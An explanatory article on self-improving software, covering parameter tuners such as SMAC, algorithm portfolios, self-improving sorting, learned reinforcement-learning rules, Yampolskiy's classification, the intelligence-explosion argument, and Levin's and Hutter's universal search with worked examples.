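# Self-improving wrappers and systems that replace themselves

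## What is a self-improving wrapper?

A self-improving wrapper is a program that runs a problem solver, measures how well the solver performs, and changes it. Some wrappers only tune a few settings, while others rewrite the solver. The most ambitious designs search the space of all programs and may replace the whole system, including themselves, with a better program.

Suppose one program solves sliding-tile puzzles, in which numbered tiles have to go back into order. It tries sequences of moves and stores up to 1,000 positions to avoid visiting them twice. A second program runs it on a hundred puzzles, checks the solutions and adds up the time. The second program then raises the limit to 10,000 positions and runs the same hundred puzzles again. It keeps the new limit if the solutions are still right and the total time has fallen, and otherwise restores the old one.

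The first program is the *solver*, the procedure that works on the problems. The second is the *wrapper*. The limit on remembered positions is a *parameter*, a setting that the wrapper can change without changing the solver's program. The rule for keeping or dropping the new limit is the *evaluator*, the test, score or proof that a system uses to decide whether a changed version is better.

The second program could also write a third program that both solves puzzles and looks for improvements. It would test the third program on the hundred puzzles, start it, and then shut down the first program and itself. This is *self-replacement*, in which a new program takes over and the old system, including its wrapper, no longer runs.

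The evaluator in this example never changes, but in other systems it can. *The Red Queen hypothesis* (University of Cambridge, 2026) describes a system that keeps its evaluator fixed during each phase of the search so that scores remain comparable. At checkpoints, the system can replace the evaluator with one that does better on trusted examples with known answers, and it then discards the old evaluator's scores.

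### Two uses of the word

"Wrapper" has no standard definition. Here it means the code around a solver that runs it, measures its results and changes it. Two existing uses come close to this.

One example from machine learning is the wrapper in Kohavi and John's *Wrappers for feature subset selection* (1997), which treats a learning algorithm as a black box. The wrapper runs the algorithm with different subsets of the available data columns and keeps the subset with the best estimated accuracy. Here, the learning algorithm is the solver, the choice of columns is a parameter, and the accuracy estimate is the evaluator.

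The other use concerns language models. A model by itself only takes in and puts out text, so it needs surrounding code to run a command, read a file or carry anything over from one call to the next. Programmers call this code a *scaffold* or *harness*. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines it as the system that enables a model to act as an agent by processing inputs, coordinating the model's use of tools and returning results. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) defines it more broadly, as all code, configuration and execution logic other than the model.

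Some writers distinguish the scaffold from the harness. In Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), the scaffold is what the model works from (its instructions and the descriptions of its tools), and the harness is the loop that calls the model, carries out its tool calls and decides when to stop. The glossary also notes that many of these terms have no universally accepted definition. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) gives a practical reason for dropping the distinction: the harness keeps reassembling the scaffold's contents while the agent runs, so the two do not stay separate.

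*Harness Engineering* (2026) distinguishes an agent harness, which wraps a model to make it act, from an evaluation harness, which wraps an agent to run it against test tasks. A self-improving wrapper needs both functions. It also needs code that edits its instructions, tools or loop in response to the scores, which neither kind of harness has to include. Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, names four conditions for an agent harness: a loop of reasoning, action and observation; an interface to tools; management of what the model sees; and control mechanisms such as limits and checks. Learning is explicitly not among them, so an ordinary harness can run indefinitely without improving anything.

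### Four degrees of change

Wrappers differ most in how much of the system they can alter.

| Degree | What can change | In the puzzle example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Parameters | The limit on remembered positions |
| 2 | The choice among given procedures | Which of three ready-made solvers runs on large puzzles |
| 3 | The search procedure itself | A newly written method of searching for moves, or for better solvers |
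| 4 | The whole system, wrapper included | One new program in place of both old ones |

At the first two degrees, a programmer has specified all the options in advance, so the system can do no better than the best of them. This limits the system but is also a safeguard, since somebody has presumably checked that each option works.

At the third degree, the system writes procedures that nobody supplied. The solver searches for a solution, while the wrapper searches for a better solver. Changing the wrapper's search matters more because every later improvement comes out of it. An early example is Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1987 diploma thesis, which Yampolskiy, in *Analysis of Types of Self-Improving Software*, counts among the first concrete algorithms of this kind. Schmidhuber started from genetic programming, a method that breeds programs by altering and recombining them and keeping the fittest,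 and applied it to itself to evolve better methods of genetic programming. *On Learning How to Learn Learning Strategies*, a report on a later system, explains that random mutation and recombination are "dumb" search strategies that never adapt, whereas a system that can evolve its own strategies might learn to search more cleverly.

*An Exploratory Toy AI Takeoff Model* describes a very simple version of the fourth degree. An algorithm searches part of a space of algorithms, each with a number that measures its power to optimize. If it finds a better algorithm, it modifies itself to become that one. It stops when it has searched the whole space or proved that nothing better exists. The model assumes that the algorithm can simply read this number, but in practice, determining it is most of the difficulty. Schmidhuber's *Gödel machine* is a much more careful design at this degree. It is a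 hypothetical program that rewrites its own code when it can prove mathematically that the new strategy is better, according to the summary in Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*.

### Yampolskiy's three levels

*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) gives the best-known classification of self-changing programs. It distinguishes three levels based on what a program's changes achieve rather than how far they reach.

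*Self-modification* changes a program's code without making the program better at anything. Computer viruses do this to escape detection. Such a program has no evaluator, so it falls outside the four degrees.

*Self-improvement* means optimizing a program against a well-understood measure while leaving the underlying algorithm mostly unchanged. Yampolskiy includes in this category parameter tuning and choosing the best algorithm for a given kind of problem, and he expects diminishing returns once the easy gains are gone.

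*Recursive self-improvement* can repeatedly replace the original algorithm with a completely different approach, with each new version better than the original at optimizing later versions. All recursive self-improvement is self-improvement, and all self-improvement is self-modification.

*Recursive self-improvement* is improvement that also raises the system's ability to make further improvements. The term refers to a change's effect on later changes, not to how much of the system changes, so the last two degrees are not always recursive and the first two sometimes are. One of Yampolskiy's examples is a supercompiler, a program that rewrites other programs so that they run faster. Applied to its own source code, it produces a new supercompiler that can replace the old one, which is a change of the whole program. Yet the gain might be 20% on the first pass, 3% on the second, and zero after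 a few more. (The figures are illustrative; Yampolskiy reports no measurement.) Conversely, a wrapper that tunes just one of its own parameters, such as how many puzzles it uses to test each candidate, may find every later improvement sooner.

In 2015, Yampolskiy called recursive self-improvement a purely theoretical concept, with no working software known to exist. Yet he also credits Schmidhuber with concrete algorithms, one of which, he says, had already solved complex tasks. Perhaps he meant that no system had kept improving itself through many fundamental rewrites. He wrote this before language models could write useful code.

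### What "more efficient" can mean

An evaluator has to measure something, and "more efficient" covers at least three different things.

The simplest kind of improvement is taking less time per problem. Yampolskiy also counts using less memory, and separates gains within one complexity class (a family of problems grouped by how the resources they require grow with their size) from the more fundamental gains of moving to a different class. The usual notation for growth leaves out any *constant factor*, a slowdown that stays the same however large the problem gets, so a program with a better growth rate can still be slower in practice. If one solver takes 1,000 × *n* steps on a puzzle with *n* tiles and another takes *n*², the first has the better growth rate, but the second is faster on every puzzle with fewer than 1,000 tiles.

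A solver that learns from worked examples can also become more efficient by needing less data. An improved version might reach the same skill with 500 solved puzzles instead of 10,000, though it may well be slower at solving each new puzzle.

A wrapper can also compare versions by how many problems they solve within a fixed budget. For example, two versions of the puzzle solver might each get a hundred puzzles, with at most a minute per puzzle. Version A solves 90 of them in five seconds each and fails on the rest, while version B takes twenty seconds each but solves 97. The wrapper keeps B if it counts solved puzzles, but it would keep A if it compared the time per solved puzzle.

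Speed is especially easy to confuse with ability. In *Self-improving AI*, Hall (2007) extrapolated from the historical growth of computing power that ten years after a human-level AI arrives, the same software would run 1,000 times as fast as a person on hardware of the same cost, and could read an average book in one second. Hall treats what the system could ever learn as a separate question, because a faster computer of the same general type can compute only what the slower one could compute eventually. Similarly, Yampolskiy does not count buying more memory or a faster processor as recursive self-improvement, because the system gets faster without getting better at improving itself.

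### How a program can edit itself

A program that contains its own source code would seem to contain a copy of itself, which would contain another copy, and so on without end. Course slides from Harvey Mudd College raise the related question of whether a machine that prints another machine's description has to be larger or more powerful than that machine.

Ordinary computers can get around this. Source code is text, so a program can open its own source file like any other file. The running code is accessible too. *CSci 301 Lecture Notes* points out that an operating system copies a program from disk into memory to launch it and can tell the program where the copy is, after which the program can read and duplicate itself. A program can also produce a new version of itself without altering the instructions it is executing. It can write the edited text to a new file, run that file on some test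 problems, and hand over control only if the results are good.

A program can even print its own text without reading it from a file. *The Recursion Theorem* (Minea, 2019) splits such a program into a block of code and a block of stored text that describes only the code. The code prints the stored text twice, once in quotation marks, as data, and once without them, as code. Together the two printouts make up the entire program. The stored text doesn't have to include a description of itself, which would cause an infinite regress, because the code produces that part by adding the quotation marks.

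Stephen Kleene proved the general result, the recursion theorem, in 1938. For any computation that takes a program's description as input, there is a program that performs that computation on its own description. *Notes on Self-Reference in Computation* (Fenner, 2024) states that machines "can refer to themselves while performing other duties," which can include editing their own descriptions.

The puzzle wrapper stores a few pages of text, changes a line, and runs the result to see what happens. It doesn't have to simulate itself, so it avoids an objection raised by Yampolskiy that seems to bring the paradox back. According to this objection, a system needs all of its memory to model itself, which leaves none to record the result, and any memory it adds must be modeled too. That is a problem for a program that tries to predict its own complete behavior by running a full model of itself.

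After enough rewrites, little or none of a system's original code may remain, so it is unclear what "self" means in "self-improvement". Yampolskiy suggests reading the phrase as "recursive source-code improvement", in which the system tries to create a different system that is better at achieving the same goals.

### Origins

The idea is about as old as the electronic computer. In 1950 Alan Turing estimated that sixty programmers working at his own pace would need about fifty years to write a program equal to an adult mind. He proposed instead to write a program closer to a child's mind and educate it. Hall estimates that teaching such a *child machine* would take less than 1% of the labor of programming the adult directly. Turing's machine learns, but a human teacher does most of what a wrapper would do.

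The 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth conference, the meeting that gave artificial intelligence its name, listed "Self-Improvement" as the fifth of seven aspects of the AI problem. John McCarthy and his co-authors thought a truly intelligent machine would probably carry out activities best described as self-improvement. They mentioned that some schemes for doing this already existed and suggested that the question could also be studied abstractly.

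In the mid-1960s the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

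The definition establishes the first step, a machine that out-designs people, but not the size of the later steps. If each gain in intelligence brings a smaller gain in the ability to design the next machine, the series can level off. The philosopher David Chalmers, whose version of the argument Yampolskiy cites, explicitly states the missing premise that increases in intelligence must bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design further systems. Skeptics in AI called the belief that a machine could go on improving itself without limit the "bootstrap fallacy", and in 2007 Hall granted that the experimental evidence so far supported them.

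## How does a wrapper tune a solver from experience?

The wrapper for sliding-tile puzzles raised one limit, ran its hundred puzzles again and compared the total times. Most tuning wrappers repeat the same loop:

1. Propose a new setting for one or more parameters.
2. Run the solver with that setting on sample problems.
3. Estimate from the results how the setting would do on other problems of the same kind.
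4. Keep the setting if the estimate beats the best one so far, and otherwise discard it.
5. Go back to step 1 until the time runs out.

The second step usually takes the longest. A solver with ten parameters and five possible values for each has 9,765,625 settings. If each setting takes one minute to run on the hundred puzzles, trying them all takes more than 18 years. Tuning methods therefore differ mainly in how they choose which settings to try and how soon they stop testing a bad one.

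### Scoring a solver that learns

*Automatic Parameter Selection by Minimizing Estimated Error* (Kohavi and John, 1995) applied the loop to programs that learn from examples. Suppose the solver learns to recognize spam from 1,000 labeled messages, and one parameter controls how closely its rules must fit those messages. A wrapper that scored each setting on the same 1,000 messages would favor a solver that memorized them.

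The usual remedy is *cross-validation*. The wrapper splits the messages into ten parts of 100. For each setting, it trains the solver on nine parts and counts the errors on the tenth. It does this ten times, leaving out a different part each time, and uses the average error as its estimate for that setting. It then picks the setting with the lowest estimate and uses it to train the solver on all 1,000 messages.

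Pentaho's *CVParameterSelection* describes how WEKA, a machine-learning toolkit, can tune parameters by cross-validation. The user names a parameter and gives its lowest value, its highest value and the number of steps between them. Testing ten values with ten-part cross-validation takes 100 training runs, and adding a second parameter with ten values raises that to 1,000.

The lowest of many estimates is probably too low, because it was selected partly by luck. In their later work on choosing data columns, Kohavi and John kept a test set outside the loop and used it only to judge the final result.

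### Predicting which settings are worth a run

Programs for hard logical and planning problems often have dozens of parameters. CPLEX, a commercial optimizer from IBM, has 76 that affect how it searches. In *Sequential Model-Based Optimization for General Algorithm Configuration*, Hutter, Hoos and Leyton-Brown define *algorithm configuration* as finding the parameter setting that minimizes a measure such as running time for a given solver and set of problems. Their wrapper, SMAC, saves time by predicting how well a setting will perform before running the solver with it.

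The predictions come from ten decision trees. Each tree applies a series of tests to the setting and to measurable features of the problem, such as its size, and ends in a predicted running time. SMAC uses the average of the ten predictions as its estimate and their spread as a measure of uncertainty. It then ranks candidates by *expected improvement*, the average amount by which a candidate would beat the current best, counting zero whenever it would do worse. A candidate can rank high because its predicted time is short or because the ten predictions vary widely. Predictions take little compute, so SMAC ranks more than 10,000 candidates in each round and runs only a few. It alternates these few with random candidates, which provide unbiased training data for the trees.

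SMAC then compares each candidate with the current best setting, first on one problem that the current best has already tried, then on two more, then on four more, and so on. It drops the candidate as soon as the candidate performs worse on average than the current best on the same problems. Using the same problems keeps either setting from gaining an advantage by drawing easy ones. A candidate has to match the current best on every run before replacing it, so a poor one usually fails after a few runs.

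A single run can also waste a lot of time, so the wrapper needs to stop bad runs early. The 2011 version of SMAC had only a fixed time limit per run, whereas ParamILS, an older tool from the same group, could adapt the limit. In one test with a limit of 10,000 seconds, SMAC used two days of processor time on 49 runs. Fifteen of them hit the limit, though SMAC could safely have stopped them within 100 seconds. Its results on that set of problems were three times worse than ParamILS's.

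Hutter and colleagues gave SMAC five hours to tune each solver, with a limit of five seconds per run, and then measured the solver on problems not used in the tuning. SAPS is a solver for *satisfiability* problems, which ask whether some choice of true and false values can meet a list of logical conditions. Tuning cut its average time on a set of graph-coloring problems from 2.50 seconds to 0.177, making it about 14 times as fast. On one set of optimization problems, tuning cut CPLEX's average time from 4.87 seconds to 1.20. A run that reached the limit counted as five seconds, so the untuned CPLEX was probably slower than its figure suggests.

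UBC's project web page, *SMAC* (2011), claims speed-ups "by orders of magnitude on certain instance distributions". The six multi-problem tests in the paper gave speed-ups between 1.4 and 14 times, so the graph-coloring result is the exception. With CPLEX, five hours of tuning saved 3.67 seconds per problem, so it takes about 4,900 problems to recover the tuning time.

Improving one objective can worsen another. For example, a solver's fastest setting may give poorer answers. *MO-SMAC* (Rook, Benjamins and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to several objectives at once.

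SMAC has parameters too, including the number of trees. Hutter and colleagues kept these fixed but planned to have SMAC tune them. If that worked, it would be a modest case of recursive self-improvement.

### Dividing time among several solvers

SMAC chooses one setting for a whole class of problems. That works badly if one solver is fast on half of the problems and hopeless on the rest. A *dynamic algorithm portfolio* runs several solvers side by side and keeps changing how much time each one gets.

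*Dynamic Algorithm Portfolios*, by Gagliolo and Schmidhuber, describes an early version of such a wrapper, which combined 76 genetic algorithms and gave them 21 problems in order of difficulty. On the first problem, every algorithm got an equal share of the time. As results came in, the wrapper moved toward giving half of each time slice to the algorithm it predicted would finish first, a quarter to the next, and so on. It also learned from algorithms that had not finished. If one algorithm has run for 40 seconds when another solves the problem, the first must need more than 40 seconds.

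The conventional alternative was to run all 76 algorithms on each of the first 18 problems and then learn which one to choose. The portfolio's training took less than a thousandth of that time. The conventional method was faster on two of the last three problems but much slower on the other, so the portfolio took less time in total. Three problems are too few to show which method chooses better.

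In *Learning dynamic algorithm portfolios*, Gagliolo and Schmidhuber (2006) then tested an improved wrapper, GambleTA, on much longer sequences. GambleTA has several rules for dividing the time, one of which always gives equal shares. It mixes the shares these rules propose and gives more weight to rules that have worked well. If the predictions are poor, it can fall back on equal shares.

The main test of GambleTA used 1,899 satisfiability problems and two solvers. One solver guesses a solution and repairs it. It is usually quick when a solution exists but runs forever when there is none. The other searches systematically and always finishes eventually. About half the problems had a solution, and the only way to find out which was to try solving them. GambleTA learned to start with the guessing solver and switch to the systematic one if no solution turned up.

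Over the whole sequence, GambleTA took about 14% longer than an imaginary oracle that always knows which solver will be faster. Giving the solvers equal shares of time takes twice as long as the oracle, so GambleTA was about 1.75 times as fast as equal shares. These figures leave out the wrapper's computing time. In one run, the solvers needed about 24 minutes and the wrapper, written in slow code, needed about four and a half minutes. Counting that time would reduce the speed-up to roughly 1.5 times.

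GambleTA was worse than equal shares on the problems that had a solution. In the second half of the sequence, it took nearly three times as long as the oracle on these problems because it sometimes abandoned the guessing solver too early. These problems made up only about 6% of its total running time, so the loss hardly affected the overall result. Someone who needs each answer quickly might still prefer equal shares.

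On a second set of 10,664 auction problems, GambleTA came within 4% of the oracle using only two facts about each problem, the number of bids and the number of goods. An earlier selector with 28 facts per problem and a long training phase had come within 8%.

### A sorter that learns its inputs

These experiments measure how much tuning helped but cannot show how much more was possible. *Self-Improving Algorithms* (Ailon, Chazelle and colleagues, 2009) proves an answer to both questions for sorting.

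Their sorter receives one list of *n* numbers after another. The number at each position comes from its own fixed distribution, independently of the numbers at other positions. The sorter does not know these distributions in advance. The numbers could be readings from *n* thermometers in different places, always listed in the same order. The independence assumption fails if a heat wave raises many of the readings together.

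During a training phase, the sorter uses an ordinary method and collects information. It pools the numbers from about the first log *n* lists, sorts them and keeps every (log *n*)-th one as a marker. The markers divide the number line into bins, each of which should receive only a few numbers from any future list. The sorter counts how often the number at each position in a list lands in each bin. It then uses these counts to build a search tree for each position, with the most likely bins near the top.

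After training, the sorter switches to a faster, fixed version, which uses the tree for each position to find the right bin for its number, sorts the few numbers within each bin, and reads the bins off in order. If the number at a position nearly always lands in the same bin, placing it takes very few comparisons.

The expected time of the new version is of order *n* + *H*, where *H* is the *entropy* of the output order. The output order is the arrangement of positions that sorts the list, such as "third number first, then the first, then the second". The entropy is the sum of *p* × log₂(1/*p*) over all possible orders, where *p* is the probability of a given order. It is zero if the order is always the same, and about *n* log₂ *n* for large *n* if every order is equally likely.

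In this example, each list has four numbers. The second is always 20 and the third is always 30. The first is 10 or 40 and the fourth is 5 or 50, each with equal probability.

| First number | Fourth number | Sorted list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 50 | 10, 20, 30, 50 |
| 10 | 5 | 5, 10, 20, 30 |
| 40 | 50 | 20, 30, 40, 50 |
| 40 | 5 | 5, 20, 30, 40 |

Each row requires a different order and has probability 1/4, so the entropy is 4 × 1/4 × log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Two comparisons are enough, one to check whether the first number is below 20 and one to check whether the fourth is. If all 24 arrangements of four numbers are equally likely, sorting them takes at least log₂ 24, or about 4.6, comparisons on average.

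Any sorter that works by comparisons needs at least *H* of them on average. The sequence of yes-or-no answers must identify the input's order, so it is a binary code for that order, and Claude Shannon's coding theorem states that such a code needs at least *H* bits on average. Writing out the sorted list takes another *n* steps. The trained sorter is therefore as fast as any comparison sorter can be on these inputs, up to a constant factor.

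The gain can be large even when the individual lists look random. Ailon and colleagues assign each position two randomly chosen values, and each list uses one of the two with equal probability. With 1,000 positions, the entropy is at most 1,000 bits, compared with about 8,530 for a completely random order. A method that looks for nearly sorted stretches gains nothing here, because each list on its own is a random shuffle and the regularity appears only across many lists.

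To reach this speed, the sorter in its simplest form needs storage of order *n*². Cutting the search trees short reduces this to order *n*^(1+ε), for any ε above zero, but multiplies the expected time by about 1/ε. Ignoring constant factors, a list of 1,000 numbers with ε = 1/2 needs about 32,000 units of storage instead of a million and takes twice as long to sort. Ailon and colleagues proved that this trade-off is essentially the best possible.

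Without the independence assumption, a sorter that reaches the bound for every possible source of lists needs a number of bits of memory that grows exponentially in *n* log *n*. *A Generalization of Self-Improving Algorithms* (Cheng, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) studies a middle case, in which the positions fall into unknown groups and a single hidden quantity determines every number in a group, as the weather might for thermometers in the same town. If the numbers depend on that quantity in a well-behaved way, a sorter can still reach order *n* + *H* after a longer training phase.

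### Learning the learning rule

DiscoRL, which Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2025, changes how the solver learns. It applies to *reinforcement learning*, in which a program called an agent tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts its behavior. The agent has a policy, which gives the probability of each action, and it predicts what will happen next. A learning rule determines how new experience changes the policy and the predictions. Researchers normally write this rule by hand.

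DiscoRL replaces the handwritten rule with a neural network. The network takes in an agent's experience and outputs targets, and the agent shifts its policy and predictions toward them. Many agents learn in parallel under the current rule. An outer loop measures their performance, calculates which small changes to the network would have improved it, and makes those changes. According to *GREMLIN* (2026), which follows the same procedure on a smaller scale, DiscoRL replaced each agent after 20 to 200 million steps. The rule therefore had to work for new agents as well as experienced ones.

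The designers also did not specify what some of the predictions should mean. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) had already examined whether a machine could find alternatives to value functions, the standard estimates of future reward. According to Google DeepMind's *disco rl*, the predictions discovered in DiscoRL capture upcoming events such as large rewards, and how uncertain the agent's policy will be.

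The version called Disco57 learned its rule on 57 Atari video games. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026) gives its score on the Atari benchmark as 13.86, higher than any earlier handwritten rule. The score is an average over the middle half of the results, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human player. Because the rule came from these same games, the score does not show whether it works elsewhere. However, the rule also performed well on ProcGen, Crafter and NetHack, three game benchmarks that were not used to discover it. A second version, Disco103, learned from a more varied set of environments and did better still.

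*GREMLIN* reports that this took about 600 million steps of experience per game, or 34.2 billion in all. It is also unclear how well the rule carries over to other settings. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) studies an agent whose teammate is also learning, so an action that worked before may stop working.

DiscoRL goes further than ordinary tuning because it found a rule that no person wrote. But people wrote its outer loop, which stays the same throughout. DiscoRL does not use the rules it discovers to get better at discovering rules.

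### The ceiling

Tuning can fail by fitting the sample problems too closely. Hutter and colleagues included CPLEX's own tuning tool in their comparison. For one set of problems, the setting it chose took an average of 0.86 seconds on unseen problems, while the default took 0.74. Using more sample problems reduces this risk, but running every candidate on all of them multiplies the computing time.

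Even perfect tuning is limited to the space of settings that somebody has defined. Hutter and colleagues showed that SMAC eventually finds the best setting in that space if the number of possible settings is finite. When they restricted the parameters of SAPS to a coarse grid of values, the best setting SMAC found for the graph-coloring problems was about 1.65 times slower than the best it found without the grid. The sorter is limited in the same way. Training may make it the best possible comparison sorter but cannot turn it into a bucket sorter, which uses a number's value to calculate where it belongs. The sorter's entropy bound applies only to sorting by comparisons, so it doesn't limit bucket sort.

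A larger space may contain better solvers, but they are harder to find. Hutter and colleagues also tested a version of their wrapper that proposes settings purely at random. It nearly matched SMAC on the graph-coloring problems, where SAPS has only four parameters. With the 76 parameters of CPLEX, it reached 2.81 seconds, compared with 1.20 for SMAC on the same problems. GGA, a tuner based on a genetic algorithm, did worse in four of six tests when it searched the full space instead of the coarse grid. This difficulty is greatest for universal search, because its space contains every program.

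## How does universal search find a program, and what does it cost?

Universal search runs every possible program on a problem and gives each one a share of the running time proportional to its prior probability. It needs no knowledge of the problem except a fast way to check an answer. Sliding-tile puzzles meet this condition because, although finding the right moves can take a very long time, a checker only has to make the proposed moves and see whether the tiles end up in order.

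Leonid Levin introduced the method in *Universal Sequential Search Problems* (1973), a short paper on tasks of this kind, such as finding a proof of limited length or a copy of one network inside another. Levin stated, without a proof, that every such problem has an algorithm whose running time is within a constant factor of the best possible, plus a term that depends on the problem's length. He later recalled that the idea grew out of work by Andrei Kolmogorov and Ray Solomonoff, who had used a universal machine, one that can run any program, to define how much information a text contains. According to Schmidhuber, Levin credits similar ideas to the computer scientist Leonard Adleman.

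### Four programs by hand

A real search covers infinitely many programs, but four are enough to show how it works. Their codes are 0, 10, 110 and 111. No code is the beginning of another, so a machine that reads one bit at a time can always detect where a program ends. A program n bits long has prior probability 2^(−n), and with codes of this type the probabilities never add up to more than 1.

| Program | Code | Prior probability | What it does on this puzzle |
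| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 1/2 | Runs forever |
| B | 10 | 1/4 | Finds a solution in 30 steps |
| C | 110 | 1/8 | Finds a solution in 5 steps |
| D | 111 | 1/8 | Gives a wrong answer after 1 step |

These times include checking the answer, and nobody knows them in advance. In round *i*, the search has a budget of 2^*i* steps and runs each program *p* for at most 2^*i* × P(*p*) steps. If no answer passes the check, the budget doubles and every program restarts. The next table gives the number of steps each program uses.

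| Round | Budget | A | B | C | D | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| 4 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 15 |
| 5 | 32 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 1 | 29 |
| 6 | 64 | 32 | 16 | 5 | 0 | 53 |

In round 6, program C may run for 64 × 1/8 = 8 steps and needs only 5, so the search stops before it gets to D. By then it has used 109 steps. More than half of them went to A, but A cannot block the search because every run has a step limit.

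The search finds C before B, even though B has twice the prior probability, because B takes six times as long to run. Finding B requires a budget of 120 steps, while finding C requires only 40. These figures are *t*/P(*p*), the running time divided by the prior probability, and the search finds programs roughly in increasing order of this ratio.

In *The Application of Algorithmic Probability to Problems in Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from the 1980s, Solomonoff justifies the order with a gambling example. A gambling house offers many bets with the same prize, each with its own price and chance of winning. A gambler who wants to win while spending as little as possible on average should take the bets in order of their chance of winning per dollar, highest first. In a search, running time takes the place of price. Unlike the gambler, who knows the prices in advance, the search has to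 discover the running times by raising its time limits.

Each round is finite even when the list contains every program. A program longer than *i* bits would get less than one step in round *i*, so the search skips it until a later round.

### The time bound

Suppose that program *p* solves the problem in *t* steps, including the check. The search ends no later than the first round *i* in which 2^*i* × P(*p*) is at least *t*. In the round before, 2^(*i*−1) × P(*p*) was less than *t*, so the budget of round *i*, 2^*i* steps, is less than 2*t*/P(*p*). The probabilities add up to at most 1, so no round uses more than its budget, and the last round takes fewer than 2*t*/P(*p*) steps.

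Each earlier budget was half the next, so the earlier budgets add up to less than the last one. All rounds together therefore take fewer than 4*t*/P(*p*) steps. For program C the bound is 4 × 5 × 8 = 160, and the search took 109. The bound holds for every program that solves the problem, so the one with the lowest *t*/P(*p*) gives the tightest bound.

Solomonoff gave a bound of 2*t*/P(*p*), and repeated it decades later in *Algorithmic Probability, Heuristic Programming and AGI*. Chedid (2017), in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*, gives a derivation that he credits to Solomonoff. In it, all rounds together take less than twice the last budget, and the last budget is set equal to *t*/P(*p*). The two are equal only if the program finishes exactly when its allowance runs out. If the program fell one step short in the round before, the last budget is almost 2*t*/P(*p*),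 and the total can come close to 4*t*/P(*p*). Program C needed a budget of 40, but the budgets jump from 32 to 64, and the search took 109 steps in total, which is more than the 80 given by 2*t*/P(*p*).

Solomonoff also mentions a time-shared version that needs only *t*/P(*p*) steps. It pauses programs instead of restarting them, so it never repeats work, but it needs more memory to store the state of every unfinished program.

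### What the constant factor amounts to

If a program's prior probability is 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, then 1/P(*p*) doubles with every extra bit. The last column below gives the bound of 4*t*/P(*p*) for a program that solves its problem in one second.

| Length of program | 1/P(*p*) | Longest possible search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 bits | About a million | 7 weeks |
| 50 bits | About 10^15 | 143 million years |
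| 200 bits | About 10^60 | 2 × 10^53 years |

In a language with 64 equally likely instructions, each instruction takes six bits, so 50 bits can hold only eight. Schaul and Schmidhuber note in *Towards Practical Universal Search* (2010) that for some problems the fastest program seems unlikely to fit into fewer than 50 bits of a general-purpose language.

The factor does not grow with the problem because the program's code has the same length however many tiles the puzzle has. If a 50-bit program solves a puzzle with *n* tiles in *n*² steps, universal search needs at most 2^52 × *n*² steps. A brute-force method might take 2^*n* steps. At 64 tiles both figures are 2^64, which is about 585 years at a billion steps per second. At 100 tiles, brute force takes 40 trillion years and universal search at most about 1,400. Universal search is also faster on every larger puzzle, but at these sizes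 it could take too long to be practical.

The guarantee is still strong, because it holds even if no one has thought of the fast program. If a fast solver exists for one of the hardest problems in Levin's class, universal search already solves that problem with the same growth rate in running time. A system that replaced itself with another solver for such a problem could therefore improve on universal search only by a constant factor.

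In a 2010 paper listed in ECCC's *Reports tagged with Universal Search*, Luca Trevisan asks whether the slowdown could grow as a polynomial in the program's length instead of exponentially. For any puzzle with an *m*-bit solution, there is a program that simply prints the solution. Its code is only slightly longer than *m* bits, and it finishes in about *m* steps. With a polynomial slowdown, the search would find this program quickly for every puzzle. Every problem with quickly checkable solutions would then be quick to solve, so P would equal NP, which few researchers expect.

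### Searching for proofs as well

Universal search has trouble when answers are hard to check. If a puzzle has no solution, no answer ever passes the check and the search runs forever. Other problems always have a solution, but checking it is expensive. Marcus Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, gives the example of multiplying two square tables of numbers, or matrices. He knew of no way to check the product that was faster than the multiplication itself. (Marcus Hutter is not the Hutter who worked on SMAC.)

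His algorithm uses proofs instead of checks. The user supplies a program *p*\* that solves the problem correctly but perhaps very slowly, or just a formal specification of the right answers. Three processes then work on an input *x* side by side:

1. The first gets 10% of the computing time and goes through all proofs in a formal system, in order of length. Some proofs establish that a program *p* gives the same output as *p*\* on every input and never takes longer than a time bound *t_p*. The process adds each such pair of program and bound to a list.
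2. The second also gets 10%. It calculates the bounds on the list for the input *x*, giving each calculation a share of time that depends on the length of the codes, as in Levin's search. It keeps track of the program with the lowest bound so far.
3. The third gets the remaining 80%. It runs the program with the lowest known bound for 1 step, then for 2, 4, 8 and so on, and picks the program again before each run. When a program finishes, its answer needs no check because there is a proof that it is right.

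The algorithm can thus switch to a faster solver partway through a problem. The three processes make up the wrapper, which never changes. The evaluator is a proof.

Hutter's theorem compares this algorithm with any program *p* that has such a proof. For every input *x*, the algorithm's running time is at most

5 × *t_p*(*x*) + *d_p* × time(*t_p*, *x*) + *c_p*

Here *t_p*(*x*) is the proven bound on the running time of *p*, and time(*t_p*, *x*) is the time needed to calculate that bound. The constants depend on *p* but not on *x*. If *l* stands for length in bits, they are

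*d_p* = 40 × 2^(*l*(*p*) + *l*(*t_p*))

*c_p* = 40 × 2^(*l*(proof) + 1) × O(*l*(proof)²)

where O means "at most a fixed multiple of".

The factor of 5 comes from the same doubling that produced the 4 in Levin's bound. The third process may need a run of up to 2*t_p* steps to finish the program, and that run and all the shorter ones before it take at most 4*t_p* steps in total. Because the third process gets only 80% of the time, the factor becomes 4 / 0.8 = 5. A larger share brings the factor as close to 4 as the user likes, but increases the other two constants.

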